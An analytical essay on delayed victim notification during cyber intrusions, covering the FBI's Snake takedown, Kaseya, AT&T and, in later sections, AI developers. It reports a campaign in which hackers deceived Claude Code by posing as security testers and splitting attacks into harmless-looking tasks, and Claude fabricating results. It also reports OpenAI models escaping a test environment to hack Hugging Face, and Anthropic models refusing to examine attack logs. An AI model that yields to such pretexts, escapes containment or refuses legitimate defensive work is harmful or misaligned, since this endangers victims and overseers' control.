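In some rushed installations, the operators also left function names and programmers' comments in the software. Snake's imitation of web traffic included a counter that rose predictably, so the FBI needed only two or three packets to recognise the imitation.

The FBI used this knowledge to build PERSEUS, a tool that contacted a suspected machine with the opening of Snake's greeting and the right authentication code. A clean web server would return a web page, but an infected one would give a reply that only Snake produced. PERSEUS could then complete the greeting and issue commands that Snake accepted as coming from its Russian operators. The FBI chose built-in commands that made Snake overwrite vital parts of itself and shut down, without affecting anything else on the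 computer.

Only some of this work required years of watching. Investigators could study the program's weak encryption using any copy of it. But they got the addresses and codes of other infected machines a few at a time, by following traffic from one owner's machine to the next.

### The theft from two NATO governments

Meanwhile, the FSB was stealing from American allies. Between about 2015 and 2017, the FBI monitored traffic between an American hop point and the foreign ministry of a NATO country. The FBI decrypted it and confirmed that the operators had tried to take "a large volume" of what they believed were internal United Nations and NATO documents. Between about 2017 and 2020, the FBI recorded very large transfers from a second NATO country's government computers to American hop points. Forry calls these transfers consistent with "attempted bulk theft".

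The word "attempted" may be legal caution. CISA and its partners say the FSB did take sensitive diplomatic documents from a victim in a NATO country, though they don't identify the victim. Forry doesn't say whether the FBI ever interrupted a transfer, as Stoll's staff did by adding noise to the line.

The public record doesn't show whether or when anyone told these two governments. Forry does not mention a warning to either. When the Justice Department announced the takedown on 9 May 2023, it wrote that the FBI "is engaging with local authorities" to notify victims abroad. That statement covers foreign victims in general and doesn't rule out an earlier private warning.

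A few clues suggest that somebody did warn the victims. Allied governments took part in the monitoring, and the victims may have been among them. Forry refers to what the operators "believed" the documents to be, which would fit decoys, and the ministry would have had to help plant those. The monitoring of each government also ended after two or three years, perhaps because a warning led to a clean-up. But it could equally have ended because the FSB changed its route, and "believed" may only mean that the FBI had not checked the documents.

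*Russia's Snakes Got Deplaned* (2023), an emptywheel blog post about the affidavit, guesses that the foreign ministry was Germany's. A foreign intelligence service told Germany on 19 December 2017 that hackers were inside that ministry, which matches the end of the FBI's monitoring. Other details fit less well. Der Spiegel's *Cyber Espionage Hits Berlin* reported that investigators could trace the hackers back only to late 2016, and that the hackers seemed to have taken three documents, or 240 kilobytes. A later count was six documents. If the guess is right, Germany was warned only at the end of monitoring that had lasted at least a year and perhaps nearly three.

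There is less evidence for the blog's guess that the other government was France. France was clearly a target, but many other NATO countries were too. Clubic's *La France accuse officiellement la Russie de cyberespionnage avec Turla* (2026) reported that France had formally blamed the FSB for more than ten years of attacks on its ministries, embassies and defence industry. In these attacks, hackers stole access to some email accounts at the armed forces ministry, according to Boursorama's *Russie et cybercriminalité* (2026).

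If the FBI did not inform the two governments, that is hard to defend, because it warned all seven American owners, two of whom refused to help, and the Snake network kept running. The FSB was also used to losing machines. According to CISA, when one stopped responding, the FSB would re-infect it within days, so it would have learned very little from one more machine going silent.

A foreign ministry is harder to warn discreetly than a small company, because more people have to know. Germany's secret reached the press ten weeks after the tip. But the FSB kept using Snake for five years after German news reports named the group, and the FBI kept monitoring it. So the FBI could probably tolerate the risk of confidentially warning an allied ministry.

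### Why the machines had to go down together

Removing Snake from one computer at a time didn't work well. The FBI saw it survive on some computers after their owners tried to remove it. Even a thorough removal might not last, because the FSB had recorded the users' passwords and could log in again. The FBI told owner E about an infection around 2017 and saw Snake traffic from that owner's computers in 2021.

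Disabling the machines one by one would also have revealed the method. Forry warned that the FSB could use the surviving copies of Snake to watch the operation, learn how it worked and strengthen the malware against it. CISA explains that Snake's modular design let its developers replace a communications protocol they thought compromised without rewriting the rest. A single update might therefore have made PERSEUS useless everywhere. The FBI could count on PERSEUS working only once, so it needed to reach as many machines as possible at once.

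Helping some victims early would have ended the chance of rescuing the rest, but a simultaneous operation took a lot of arranging. The eight American computers were in five states, and the FBI did not have enough trained staff to visit them all at once, so it needed a warrant for remote access. Foreign governments had to be ready to act in their own countries at the same time. The operation, called MEDUSA, went ahead on 8 May 2023.

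The last stage of the silence was short and had a deadline. PERSEUS confirmed Snake on four of the eight computers on 3 March, 66 days before the takedown. The FBI asked the court to let it delay formal notice until 3 June at the latest, but planned to tell the owners as soon as possible after the operation. Some owners may already have known, since the two computers in South Carolina could have belonged to owner D.

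The years before that are harder to assess. Senior FBI officials told reporters they had worked with companies and victims for a decade, according to CBS News. Forry does not say when PERSEUS first worked or when the foreign partners agreed to take part. Without those dates, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the delay was for preparation and how much was for collecting intelligence. A planned takedown is a good reason to wait for weeks or months, but officials could justify almost any silence by citing a takedown that is always a few years away.

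### What exposure cost, and what the takedown achieved

Snake's history also shows how much investigators lose when an intruder learns of their work. Security companies reported on Snake several times, and each time the FSB adapted it instead of abandoning it. In 2014, after reports on Snake, the developers replaced a telltale phrase in the code with a cruder one. They also made changes that CISA says directly hampered detection.

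But by about 2015 the FBI was monitoring Snake's traffic again, or still, so publicity had set investigators back without ending their ability to watch. Exposing PERSEUS would probably have done more damage, because it would have shown the FSB that the FBI could read Snake's messages and issue its commands. The public reports showed that people could recognise Snake, which the FSB could assume anyway. Investigators should therefore be much more careful to hide a capability like PERSEUS than to hide the discovery of one infected machine.

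People who followed Turla disagreed about the value of the takedown. In The Record's *Kremlin-linked ‘Snake’ espionage malware eliminated, Justice Department says*, a senior FBI official said rebuilding Snake would be "untenable" for the FSB, since defenders now had a detailed guide to finding it. John Hultquist of Mandiant expected the disruption to be temporary but thought it worthwhile during the war in Ukraine. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, doubted that the FBI should have acted at all. In remarks to CNN that emptywheel quotes, he wondered how much visibility into Turla the FBI had given up, and argued that espionage should not be handled like crime.

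Turla survived the takedown, which left its other tools and stolen passwords alone, as the Justice Department warned at the time. SC Media's *Turla group deploys new STOCKSTAY backdoor against Ukraine and Italy* (2026) describes a new program that shares code with one the group had used since 2017, so the FSB had alternatives to Snake long before the takedown. Johnson's *Russian Turla group used new toolset to silently pilfer emails from Kazakhstan* (November 2026) reports that the group was also stealing email from the Romanian government with another new set of tools. The FBI official may have been right about Snake, and Hultquist about the group.

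Guerrero-Saade's objection would be stronger if the FBI had clearly used what it saw to protect the governments being hacked. Surveillance is worth continuing if it prevents thefts, but if it mostly records them, the case for ending it grows every year.

### The Dutch inside Cozy Bear

The evidence for the Dutch operation is weaker. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, published in January 2018, relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD did not comment, and the Dutch interior minister declined to address the report, according to Satter and Corder of the Associated Press. But American officials had already described an unnamed ally's operation in very similar terms.

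According to the newspaper, AIVD hackers got into the network of a university building beside Red Square in the summer of 2014. A group known as Cozy Bear or APT29 worked there, usually about ten people at a time. The Dutch could watch what the Russians did on their computers. They also took over the security camera in the corridor, photographed everyone who entered the room and compared the faces with those of known spies. They concluded that Cozy Bear worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

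That autumn the group was inside the unclassified networks of the State Department and the White House. The State Department waited to expel the hackers. Officials told Sternstein that they had first inventoried all the malicious activity and planned the eviction carefully. On 14 November 2014, weeks after the intrusion, the department shut down its unclassified email, saying it was for maintenance. According to the Washington Post report excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*, a former official later called the maintenance explanation a "cover story" to avoid alerting the Russians.

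The Russians fought back for 24 hours, setting up a new link between the malware and its control server each time the defenders cut one. The NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, described the fight publicly in 2017 but placed it in 2015. The agency corrected the date to 2014 in Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).

The Dutch told the Americans where the control servers were, and the NSA opened a direct line to the AIVD's headquarters to get the information faster. Ledgett recalled being able to see the attackers preparing their next moves. The defenders won, and would presumably have needed much longer if they hadn't seen those preparations.

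The Russians must have known that somebody was trying to throw them out, but they did not know that the Dutch were watching them. The fight did not drive them into hiding. Kevin Mandia, head of the security company FireEye, had noticed the same boldness while responding to a breach at a US government agency in about August 2014. The hackers "knew we were observing them, but didn't go away", he said in Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017). The usual fear that discovered spies will go quiet and hide better was therefore a poor guide to this group in 2014.

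The State Department intrusion also harmed the White House. De Volkskrant reports that the Russians used their access to send a White House employee a convincing email that appeared to come from the department. The employee typed a password into a fake website, and the Russians then read correspondence with embassies and diplomats. The newspaper places this around the November fight, but Sternstein reported that the White House was already dealing with its breach in October. The email was therefore probably sent before the State Department had found the hackers, or while it was still preparing to evict them, in which case the delay gave them time to breach the White House.

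Good intelligence did not always lead to a quick defence. In 2015 the Dutch watched Cozy Bear break into the Democratic Party's network and take thousands of emails and documents. They alerted the Americans, who took months to understand what the warning meant.

### What the leaks ended

Press reports probably did not end the Dutch access. According to de Volkskrant, it lasted between one and two and a half years, so it was over by early 2017. The Washington Post's story about an ally gaining access to the hackers' cameras appeared later, in April 2017. A columnist in The Moscow Times (2018) inferred from the loss of access that Cozy Bear had discovered the Dutch, but de Volkskrant points out that a new firewall alone could have ended it.

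The leak harmed relations between the allies. According to de Volkskrant, American officials talked to reporters to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. The Dutch services were furious that a partner had revealed their methods, and became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. As a result, the next victim might be warned later, or not at all.

SecurityWeek's *Attack on Swiss Defense Firm Linked to Turla Cyberspies* describes how Swiss government investigators monitored the Russian group Turla inside RUAG, a state-owned defence company, from January 2016 until news of the attack leaked to the press that May. The investigators said the leak made their monitoring useless. Turla had been inside RUAG since at least September 2014 and was most active in the last four months of 2015, so much of the theft probably happened before the monitoring began.

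German officials found a safer way to watch the hackers. After discovering the breach on 5 January 2018, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security isolated the infected computers, copied them and simulated their normal communications. According to Der Spiegel, the hackers saw what looked like a working network but could do no further damage.

The German news agency dpa broke the story on 28 February. Armin Schuster, who chaired the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, said the leak had caused "considerable damage", according to DW's *Hack on German government network 'ongoing'* (2018). Other members were angry that they had learned of the intrusion from the press, which an earlier confidential briefing would have prevented. DW's *New cyberattack targeted German politicians* (2018) reported that by November security officials had found new attacks by the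 same group on the email accounts of members of parliament, the military and several embassies.

### Watching without leaving the victim open

Investigators watching from inside a victim's network must leave the victim exposed, because evicting the intruder ends their view of it. Investigators inside the intruder's own network can help the victim evict the intruder and still see what it does next. The Dutch helped clear Cozy Bear out of the State Department in 2014 and were still watching when it attacked the Democratic Party in 2015.

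An agency with that kind of access has little reason to ask a victim to leave an intruder connected. It may still want to limit warnings, because a defence that is too well timed could expose the source. The State Department fight suggests that this risk can sometimes be managed. The Americans used Dutch information to block one server after another, and the Dutch kept their access for at least some months afterwards.

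The FBI's hop points were somewhere in between. The FBI watched from these relays, so cleaning up one ministry would have hidden that ministry's traffic but left the rest of the network visible. Much of what it learned about Snake therefore didn't depend on any particular government staying compromised. If the two NATO governments were not told, that is harder to justify than the State Department's wait, which at least helped the department evict the intruders from its own network.

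Victims who are asked to wait should therefore ask whether the agency can already watch the intruder from somewhere other than the victim's own network. Often it can't, because such access is hard to get. The Dutch hackers prepared for weeks, and de Volkskrant still describes their success as something of a fluke.

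## The Kaseya key and AT&T: who bears the cost of a delay, and who sets its limit

The FBI has not published a schedule for its long surveillance of Snake or an account of what the victims lost. The harm caused by delay and the limits on its length are better documented in two cases involving criminals rather than a state. In 2021 the FBI held back a key that could have unlocked the files of hundreds of businesses. In 2024 the Justice Department twice let AT&T postpone telling the public that hackers had copied its customers' call records, under a securities rule that limits such delays to a fixed number of days.

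### Nineteen days with the key

Kaseya is a Florida company whose software lets IT firms manage their customers' computers remotely. In early July 2021 REvil, a Russian-speaking criminal gang, used that software to spread ransomware. Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks* gives Kaseya's figures of 54 clients infected directly and 800 to 1,500 businesses overall. Schools and hospitals were among the victims. REvil offered a master key for $70 million, according to CPO Magazine.

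The FBI soon had the key without paying. An allied foreign intelligence service had secretly hacked the gang's servers and found it there, as Alperovitch and Ward explain in *REvil Is Down—For Now* (2021). But the FBI was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to tip off the gang, so it kept the key to itself. In mid-July, before the operation began, the gang's websites went offline. The FBI gave Kaseya the key on 21 July. The wait lasted 19 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FBI withheld ransomware decryption key for 19 days from hospitals*. The public learned of the delay two months later from the Washington Post.

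The last week of the wait is the hardest to defend. Once the gang had vanished, the FBI could not carry out the operation as planned. Victims were also worse off, because those willing to pay the ransom had nobody to pay, and CPO Magazine reports that this left some of them stranded. The FBI may have expected the gang back soon, or it may still have been testing the key. It has not said publicly which.

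### What the wait cost the victims

No official estimate of the losses seems to exist. In a bipartisan letter to the FBI, the House Oversight Committee (2021) suggested that the delay might have cost victims millions of dollars. At the committee's November hearing, published as *Cracking Down on Ransomware* (2021), its senior Republican, James Comer, spoke of hundreds of millions.

The lower figure is easy to believe, since $5 million would be only about $3,300 for each of 1,500 businesses. The $200 million figure seems too high. It would mean that the wait alone cost businesses an average of at least $133,000 each, nearly as much as the average ransom payment in 2020, which the committee put at $154,108. A federal assessment cited by Becker's also found the harm less severe than officials had first feared.

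The delay also made the key less useful. A key helps most on the first day, before victims have rebuilt their systems, paid the ransom or given up on their files. By the time Kaseya received the key, many businesses had recovered in other ways at significant cost, and the company did not know how many of its 54 infected clients could still use it.

Comer asked Bryan Vorndran, the head of the FBI's cyber division, whether the FBI had estimated these losses. Vorndran replied that he was "not prepared to answer that question today". The FBI could not have made a proper gain-loss judgment without an estimate, and it could have shared any estimate with Congress in confidence. But Comer said the briefing the committee requested in September had never taken place.

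### The FBI's defence before Congress

The Senate Homeland Security Committee questioned Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, on the day the Post's story appeared, in a hearing published as *Threats to the Homeland* (2023). He would not discuss an open investigation in detail. Speaking generally, he said investigators must test a decryption key and build a tool around it before victims can use it. He said they sometimes have to calculate how to help the most people, and that they make such decisions with other agencies.

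The need for testing probably explains a few days of the wait. Vorndran later pointed out that criminals had written the decryption program, and that the FBI had tested it repeatedly in case it opened new back doors in victims' computers. But that danger comes from the gang's program, and the key also works in a program written by someone else. Kaseya asked the security company Emsisoft to build a new tool, which took about ten minutes, according to CPO Magazine. MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key as Some MSPs Suffered Encryption* reported that Kaseya released the tool the day after the FBI shared the key. Another company might have needed longer, because Emsisoft already knew REvil's ransomware well, but the FBI could have asked Emsisoft for help in the first week. When the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked Wray whether the key had been unready for three weeks,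 Wray did not answer.

Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, gave a better defence at the November hearing. If the government acts at once, he argued, the criminals may realise what it knows, escape, and later attack other companies whose networks they have already entered. If it waits too long, "then there are too many victims". The businesses REvil would have attacked next had not agreed to anything either, and a rule requiring the FBI to release every key immediately would not account for the harm to them.

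However, this argument depends on how likely the operation is to happen and succeed. The losses from waiting are nearly certain and begin on the first day, while the benefit comes later and depends partly on the criminals, who can close their websites at any time. An agency will wait too long if it counts the full benefit of a successful operation and ignores the chance that the target disappears first.

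Vorndran compared the decision to treating a relative's disease. He thought most people would accept a slower treatment and some discomfort for a lasting cure. But the patient who endures the discomfort also gets the cure, whereas a business locked out of its files in July gained little from the gang's later arrest. Unlike the American owners of computers infected with Snake, the business also had no chance to refuse.

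The day after Wray's Senate appearance, Representative Jim Langevin told a House Homeland Security Committee hearing that police might want to keep firefighters out of a burning business to preserve evidence of arson, but nobody would let the building burn for that reason. Wray replied that the FBI had to make sure there was no trace of petrol in the water it was supplying, which again addresses the question about testing but not the one about the operation.

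The agreement of several agencies is also little comfort to the victims, since all of those agencies had an interest in disrupting REvil and none had locked files. Inglis, whose office did not yet exist in July, understood from the records that the decision was a consensus. At the Senate hearing, Peters asked who had approved the decision, whether they had considered the cost, and whether the FBI had done this before. Officials should have to answer the first two questions in writing before they withhold help.

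### Did the silence pay off later?

REvil came back in September, and this time the government's access to its servers proved useful. A gang member restored the websites from a backup and unknowingly restarted systems that law enforcement already controlled, according to Arab News' *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021), a Reuters story. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, then used stolen digital keys to make a copy of the gang's extortion site, which blocked access to the real one. The gang searched its servers, found traces of the July hack and shut down. On 8 November the Justice Department unsealed charges against two men and announced it had recovered about $6 million. Polish police had arrested one of them, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, for the Kaseya attack.

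The delay in July contributed little to this, because all of it happened after Kaseya had released the key. The gang had weeks to wonder where the key had come from, yet it seems to have noticed neither the hack nor the Washington Post's story about it, as Alperovitch and Ward point out. An earlier release would have been riskier, since the gang was still online in the first half of July and might have searched its servers then. Even so, the FBI seems to have overestimated the risk that releasing the key would tip off the gang.

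The FBI might also have secretly helped a few of the most urgent victims, such as hospitals, even though it could not have helped all 1,500 businesses this way without a leak. The gang would have seen only that a victim had stopped negotiating, which also happens when a victim has good backups.

Criminals also react to discovery differently from spies. REvil's members fled when they learned they had been hacked, because they feared arrest, while the Russian state hackers in the State Department's network in 2014 stayed and fought. Exposure alone may stop a criminal gang, so a long silence is harder to justify when the hackers are criminals than when they work for a foreign intelligence service.

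### AT&T's stolen call records

On 19 April 2024 AT&T learned that somebody claimed to have copied its call logs. *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the theft affected nearly all of the company's customers. Senator Charles Grassley, in a letter to AT&T, put the number at more than 90 million people and warned that the logs might include federal agencies' records.

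According to AT&T's public filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, the thieves took telephone numbers, counts of calls and texts between them, total call times and, for some records, the identity of the mobile phone mast. They did not get names or the content of messages, but the company conceded that anyone could often find the name behind a number with public online tools.

AT&T filed this account on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim. The Justice Department had approved delays on 9 May and 5 June. AT&T said it had closed the route the thieves used, so the delays postponed only public disclosure. In the Kaseya case, by contrast, the FBI withheld the decryption key that victims needed.

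AT&T used Item 1.05(c) of Form 8-K, the form on which US public companies report important events to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the item in July 2023. A company must normally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company can extend that deadline only if the attorney general determines that disclosure would create a serious enough danger and notifies the SEC in writing.

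| Period of delay | Maximum length | Who decides | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | Attorney general | Substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second | 30 more days | Attorney general | The same risk continues |
| Final, in extraordinary circumstances | 60 more days | Attorney general | Substantial risk to national security continues |
| After 120 days | Set case by case | SEC, if the attorney general asks | The attorney general considers more delay necessary |

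The first delay period runs from the day the filing is due, not from the day the company discovers the theft. Companies apply for a delay through the FBI. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, approval depends on whether disclosure would be dangerous, not on whether the theft was. AT&T filed 64 days after the first approval, which roughly matches two 30-day periods.

### What the AT&T delay achieved

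The FBI said in a statement that AT&T had contacted it before deciding whether the incident was material. It also said that during both delays the company and the government had shared intelligence that helped the FBI's investigation and AT&T's response. The FBI did not explain what harm an earlier announcement would have done.

AT&T wrote in the filing that it understood the authorities had already apprehended at least one person. Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka in October 2024, and American prosecutors charged him and another man, John Binns, with thefts from customers of Snowflake, the cloud company that had stored AT&T's records. In December the authorities arrested Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier, who later pleaded guilty to crimes involving stolen phone records. The silence may have helped with the arrest mentioned in the filing. The announcement did not prevent the arrests of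 Moucka and Wagenius, which came months later, though investigators may have gathered useful evidence before the announcement.

Most AT&T customers probably lost little by waiting, because nobody can change a record of past calls. But a journalist's source, or somebody hiding from a violent partner, might have changed numbers or taken other precautions if told sooner. AT&T could not warn such people separately because it did not know who they were. The attorney general's test is based on how dangerous disclosure would be, and does not require anyone to consider the harm that silence does to the people in the records.

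### The rule in late 2026

In May 2025 SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, and four banking groups asked the SEC to abolish the disclosure requirement, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025). They complained, among other things, that the procedure for delay is too narrow and complicated and interferes with investigations. In April 2026 five trade associations again asked the SEC to repeal the requirement or narrow it significantly, Free Writings & Perspectives reports. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) had already called the requirement's future uncertain under a Republican-appointed majority at the SEC.

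It nevertheless appears to be still in force. When the SEC proposed less frequent financial reports in May 2026, it left the Form 8-K requirements in place, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Its large disclosure proposal in November concerned executives' and directors' pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). On 1 December the data company Equibles published *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack*, a study of filings under Item 1.05.

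Delays seem to be rare, although neither the SEC nor the Justice Department appears to publish a count. Companies made only 26 filings under Item 1.05 between December 2023 and early 2025, according to Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. A delay normally ends with such a filing, so few companies can have completed a delay in that period.

At least one other company, the networking firm F5, has used the provision. F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that state hackers had entered its systems, where they took source code and details of unrepaired flaws in its products. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 announced the breach on 15 October and released security updates the same day. Its customers had been at risk without knowing it, but they could install the updates as soon as they heard about the breach. Time to prepare fixes is a better reason for a delay than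 the hope of an arrest, because the customers who bear the risk also benefit.

### A deadline or the investigators' discretion

Under the securities rule, silence ends on a fixed date unless a senior official extends it, whereas in the Kaseya case it lasted until the FBI and its partner agencies decided to end it. A renewal date also forces officials to check whether the original reason still applies. In a mid-July review of the Kaseya case, they would have had to explain why the FBI should protect an operation against a gang that had just disappeared.

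But a deadline does not guarantee a short delay: AT&T's lasted more than three times as long as Kaseya's. AT&T's delay was probably less harmful, though, because a copied call log does not stop a hospital from working. The first delay period should therefore depend on how quickly the harm grows. The SEC's first period of 30 days would have covered the whole 19-day wait at Kaseya without a review. A review every two or three days would be more sensible when ransomware victims cannot open their files, and perhaps also when somebody could misuse a stolen AI model at once.

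The securities rule is also only partly independent of the investigators. The FBI receives the company's request, and the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, rules on it for the first 120 days. The SEC has to agree only to delays beyond that. Grassley cited both approvals when he wrote to the Justice Department about the AT&T breach, but Congress could ask such questions only after the delay was over. A stricter system would send the first renewal to someone outside the investigation, with an estimate of the victims' losses and a date for the operation meant to make up for them.

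## AI developers, 2023–2026: what they watched, what they stopped and what they told

AT&T kept quiet with the Justice Department's approval. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did not tell the authorities when a hacker broke in in 2023. Since then, AI developers have also had to deal with hostile customers. Spies have used a company's model to attack other organisations, and rival developers have copied a model's abilities by sending it millions of requests. The developers could watch these customers from their own servers, so they had to decide how long to keep watching.

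### The breach of OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. The public learned of the breach about fifteen months later, when two people familiar with it spoke to the New York Times, according to Fox Business's *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024).

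OpenAI made no announcement because the hacker had taken no information about its customers or partners. It did not alert the FBI either. Fortune (2024) reported that the company did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government.

The first reason is fairly good. Postal workers could have watched their bank accounts if their employer had warned them sooner, but nobody outside OpenAI could have done much about a stolen discussion of model design. The second is weaker, because OpenAI judged the hacker's identity on its own, and the FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods or internet addresses from other cases. Victims can misjudge an intruder, as Stoll's colleagues at Berkeley did at first.

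In response to the breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later fired him but denied that his warning was the reason.

OpenAI's silence was commercial, the kind a company keeps to protect its reputation, its plans or its customers' confidence. Investigative silence protects an effort to learn about an intruder or act against them. The two look the same from outside, and the best way to tell them apart is to ask who knows about the intrusion and what event will end the secrecy.

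OpenAI's whole staff knew about the hacker and the FBI did not, the opposite of what an investigator would want. The hacker had been reading an employee forum and might well have learned of the discovery from employees discussing the meeting, so OpenAI evidently was not trying to hide it from the hacker. No trace or takedown seems to have been in progress, so there was no set point at which the silence would end.

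Staying silent for commercial reasons can be acceptable if it does little harm, but a company cannot justify its silence by citing intelligence that nobody was collecting. OpenAI's real mistake was not reporting to the FBI confidentially. A report would have had little downside for the company, which could still have stayed silent publicly.

OpenAI was slow to tell a victim in 2026, in a case that involved no outside hacker. In July, its own AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). The victim, Hugging Face, hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell it whose models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to analyse the attack itself, and used a Chinese model because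 Anthropic's models refused to examine the logs.

Counterintelligence could not justify the wait, because there was no spy to deceive. The delay is understandable if OpenAI spent most of the ten days working out that its own models were responsible. Any further delay after it knew left Hugging Face investigating something OpenAI could have explained in a phone call.

### Ten days of mapping a spy campaign

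In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

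The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it. Claude then took another two to six hours to copy and sort a database.

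At that speed, an intruder could go from a first scan to a stolen database in a working day, so ten days is a long time to leave an automated attacker alone. Stoll's staff could risk watching Hess, the intruder at Berkeley, for months because he typed his own commands.

Anthropic spent the ten days mapping the campaign, and meanwhile banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The FBI, by contrast, left Snake infections in place until it could disable them together.

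Each ban risked alerting the hackers before Anthropic had found their other accounts. But the risk was worth taking, because other organisations were losing data while Anthropic watched. Anthropic also had less need than Stoll to keep its hackers connected. Stoll could record only what his intruder did next, whereas Anthropic presumably already had the instructions each account had sent and could keep studying them after a ban.

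But banning an account did not remove the hackers from a victim's network. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account for later use, and Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. An unaware victim could therefore have stayed compromised long after the ban, so the warnings were more important than the bans.

Anthropic gives no dates for those warnings. Its phrase "as appropriate" may mean that it did not warn organisations the hackers had only probed. Anthropic also had to check Claude's reports to the hackers, because they sometimes contained made-up results or passwords that did not work. That could justify a day or two of checking before calling a victim, but not waiting for certainty, since the victim could check its own network faster than Anthropic could.

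The public learned of the campaign on 13 November (LexisNexis, 2025), about two months after the discovery and seven weeks after the mapping ended. Anthropic's report does not explain this seven-week delay or mention any request from investigators to stay quiet. Analysing the data and writing the report probably took much of that time. If Anthropic had already warned the victims, the delay did them little harm.

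Anthropic's report gave other defenders a detailed description of the method, but no internet addresses or file signatures they could use to look for the same group. Such indicators, which Mandiant had published for APT1, would have been less useful here because the hackers relied mostly on free security-testing tools that many people use. Anthropic says it informed industry partners privately, but other organisations could learn from the report only what such an attack looks like.

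### Did Anthropic let MiniMax carry on?

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer.

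| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies for Chinese users | Shared payment methods and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
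| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that the early detection gave it "unprecedented visibility into the life cycle of distillation attacks", from data collection to model launch.

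Anthropic may have left the intruder in place in order to learn, but it does not say so. It also does not say when it detected the campaign, which of MiniMax's accounts it banned or when it cut MiniMax off.

The rest of the announcement suggests that Anthropic was still trying to stop the campaign. The Chinese developers bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. These services run large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic could therefore recognise the campaign, block part of it and still see the rest continue.

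Blocking more aggressively would have hurt ordinary users. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic deliberately let MiniMax continue. Anthropic more likely learned from traffic it had not managed to stop, much as The New York Times learned from intruders it had failed to expel.

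Unlike the earlier victims, AI developers also have a commercial reason to act slowly, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic has acknowledged that this makes it easier for a developer to do nothing, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By October 2026 Anthropic had turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and said that it had given up meaningful revenue. There is no sign that money delayed its action against MiniMax. But a developer that says it is leaving a distiller connected to gather intelligence should also tell somebody independent how much the distiller is paying.

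Watching the campaign did produce useful evidence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that American agencies took MiniMax's 24-hour switch as a sign that the company followed Anthropic's releases and had its infrastructure ready. A developer therefore needs its defences working on the day it launches a model.

The loss from watching grew with each exchange, because every answer added a little to MiniMax's training data. A developer can weigh such a loss day by day and slow it down, but it could not do so if a thief copied the model's weights all at once.

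### What naming six companies revealed

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and listed which models several of them had copied.

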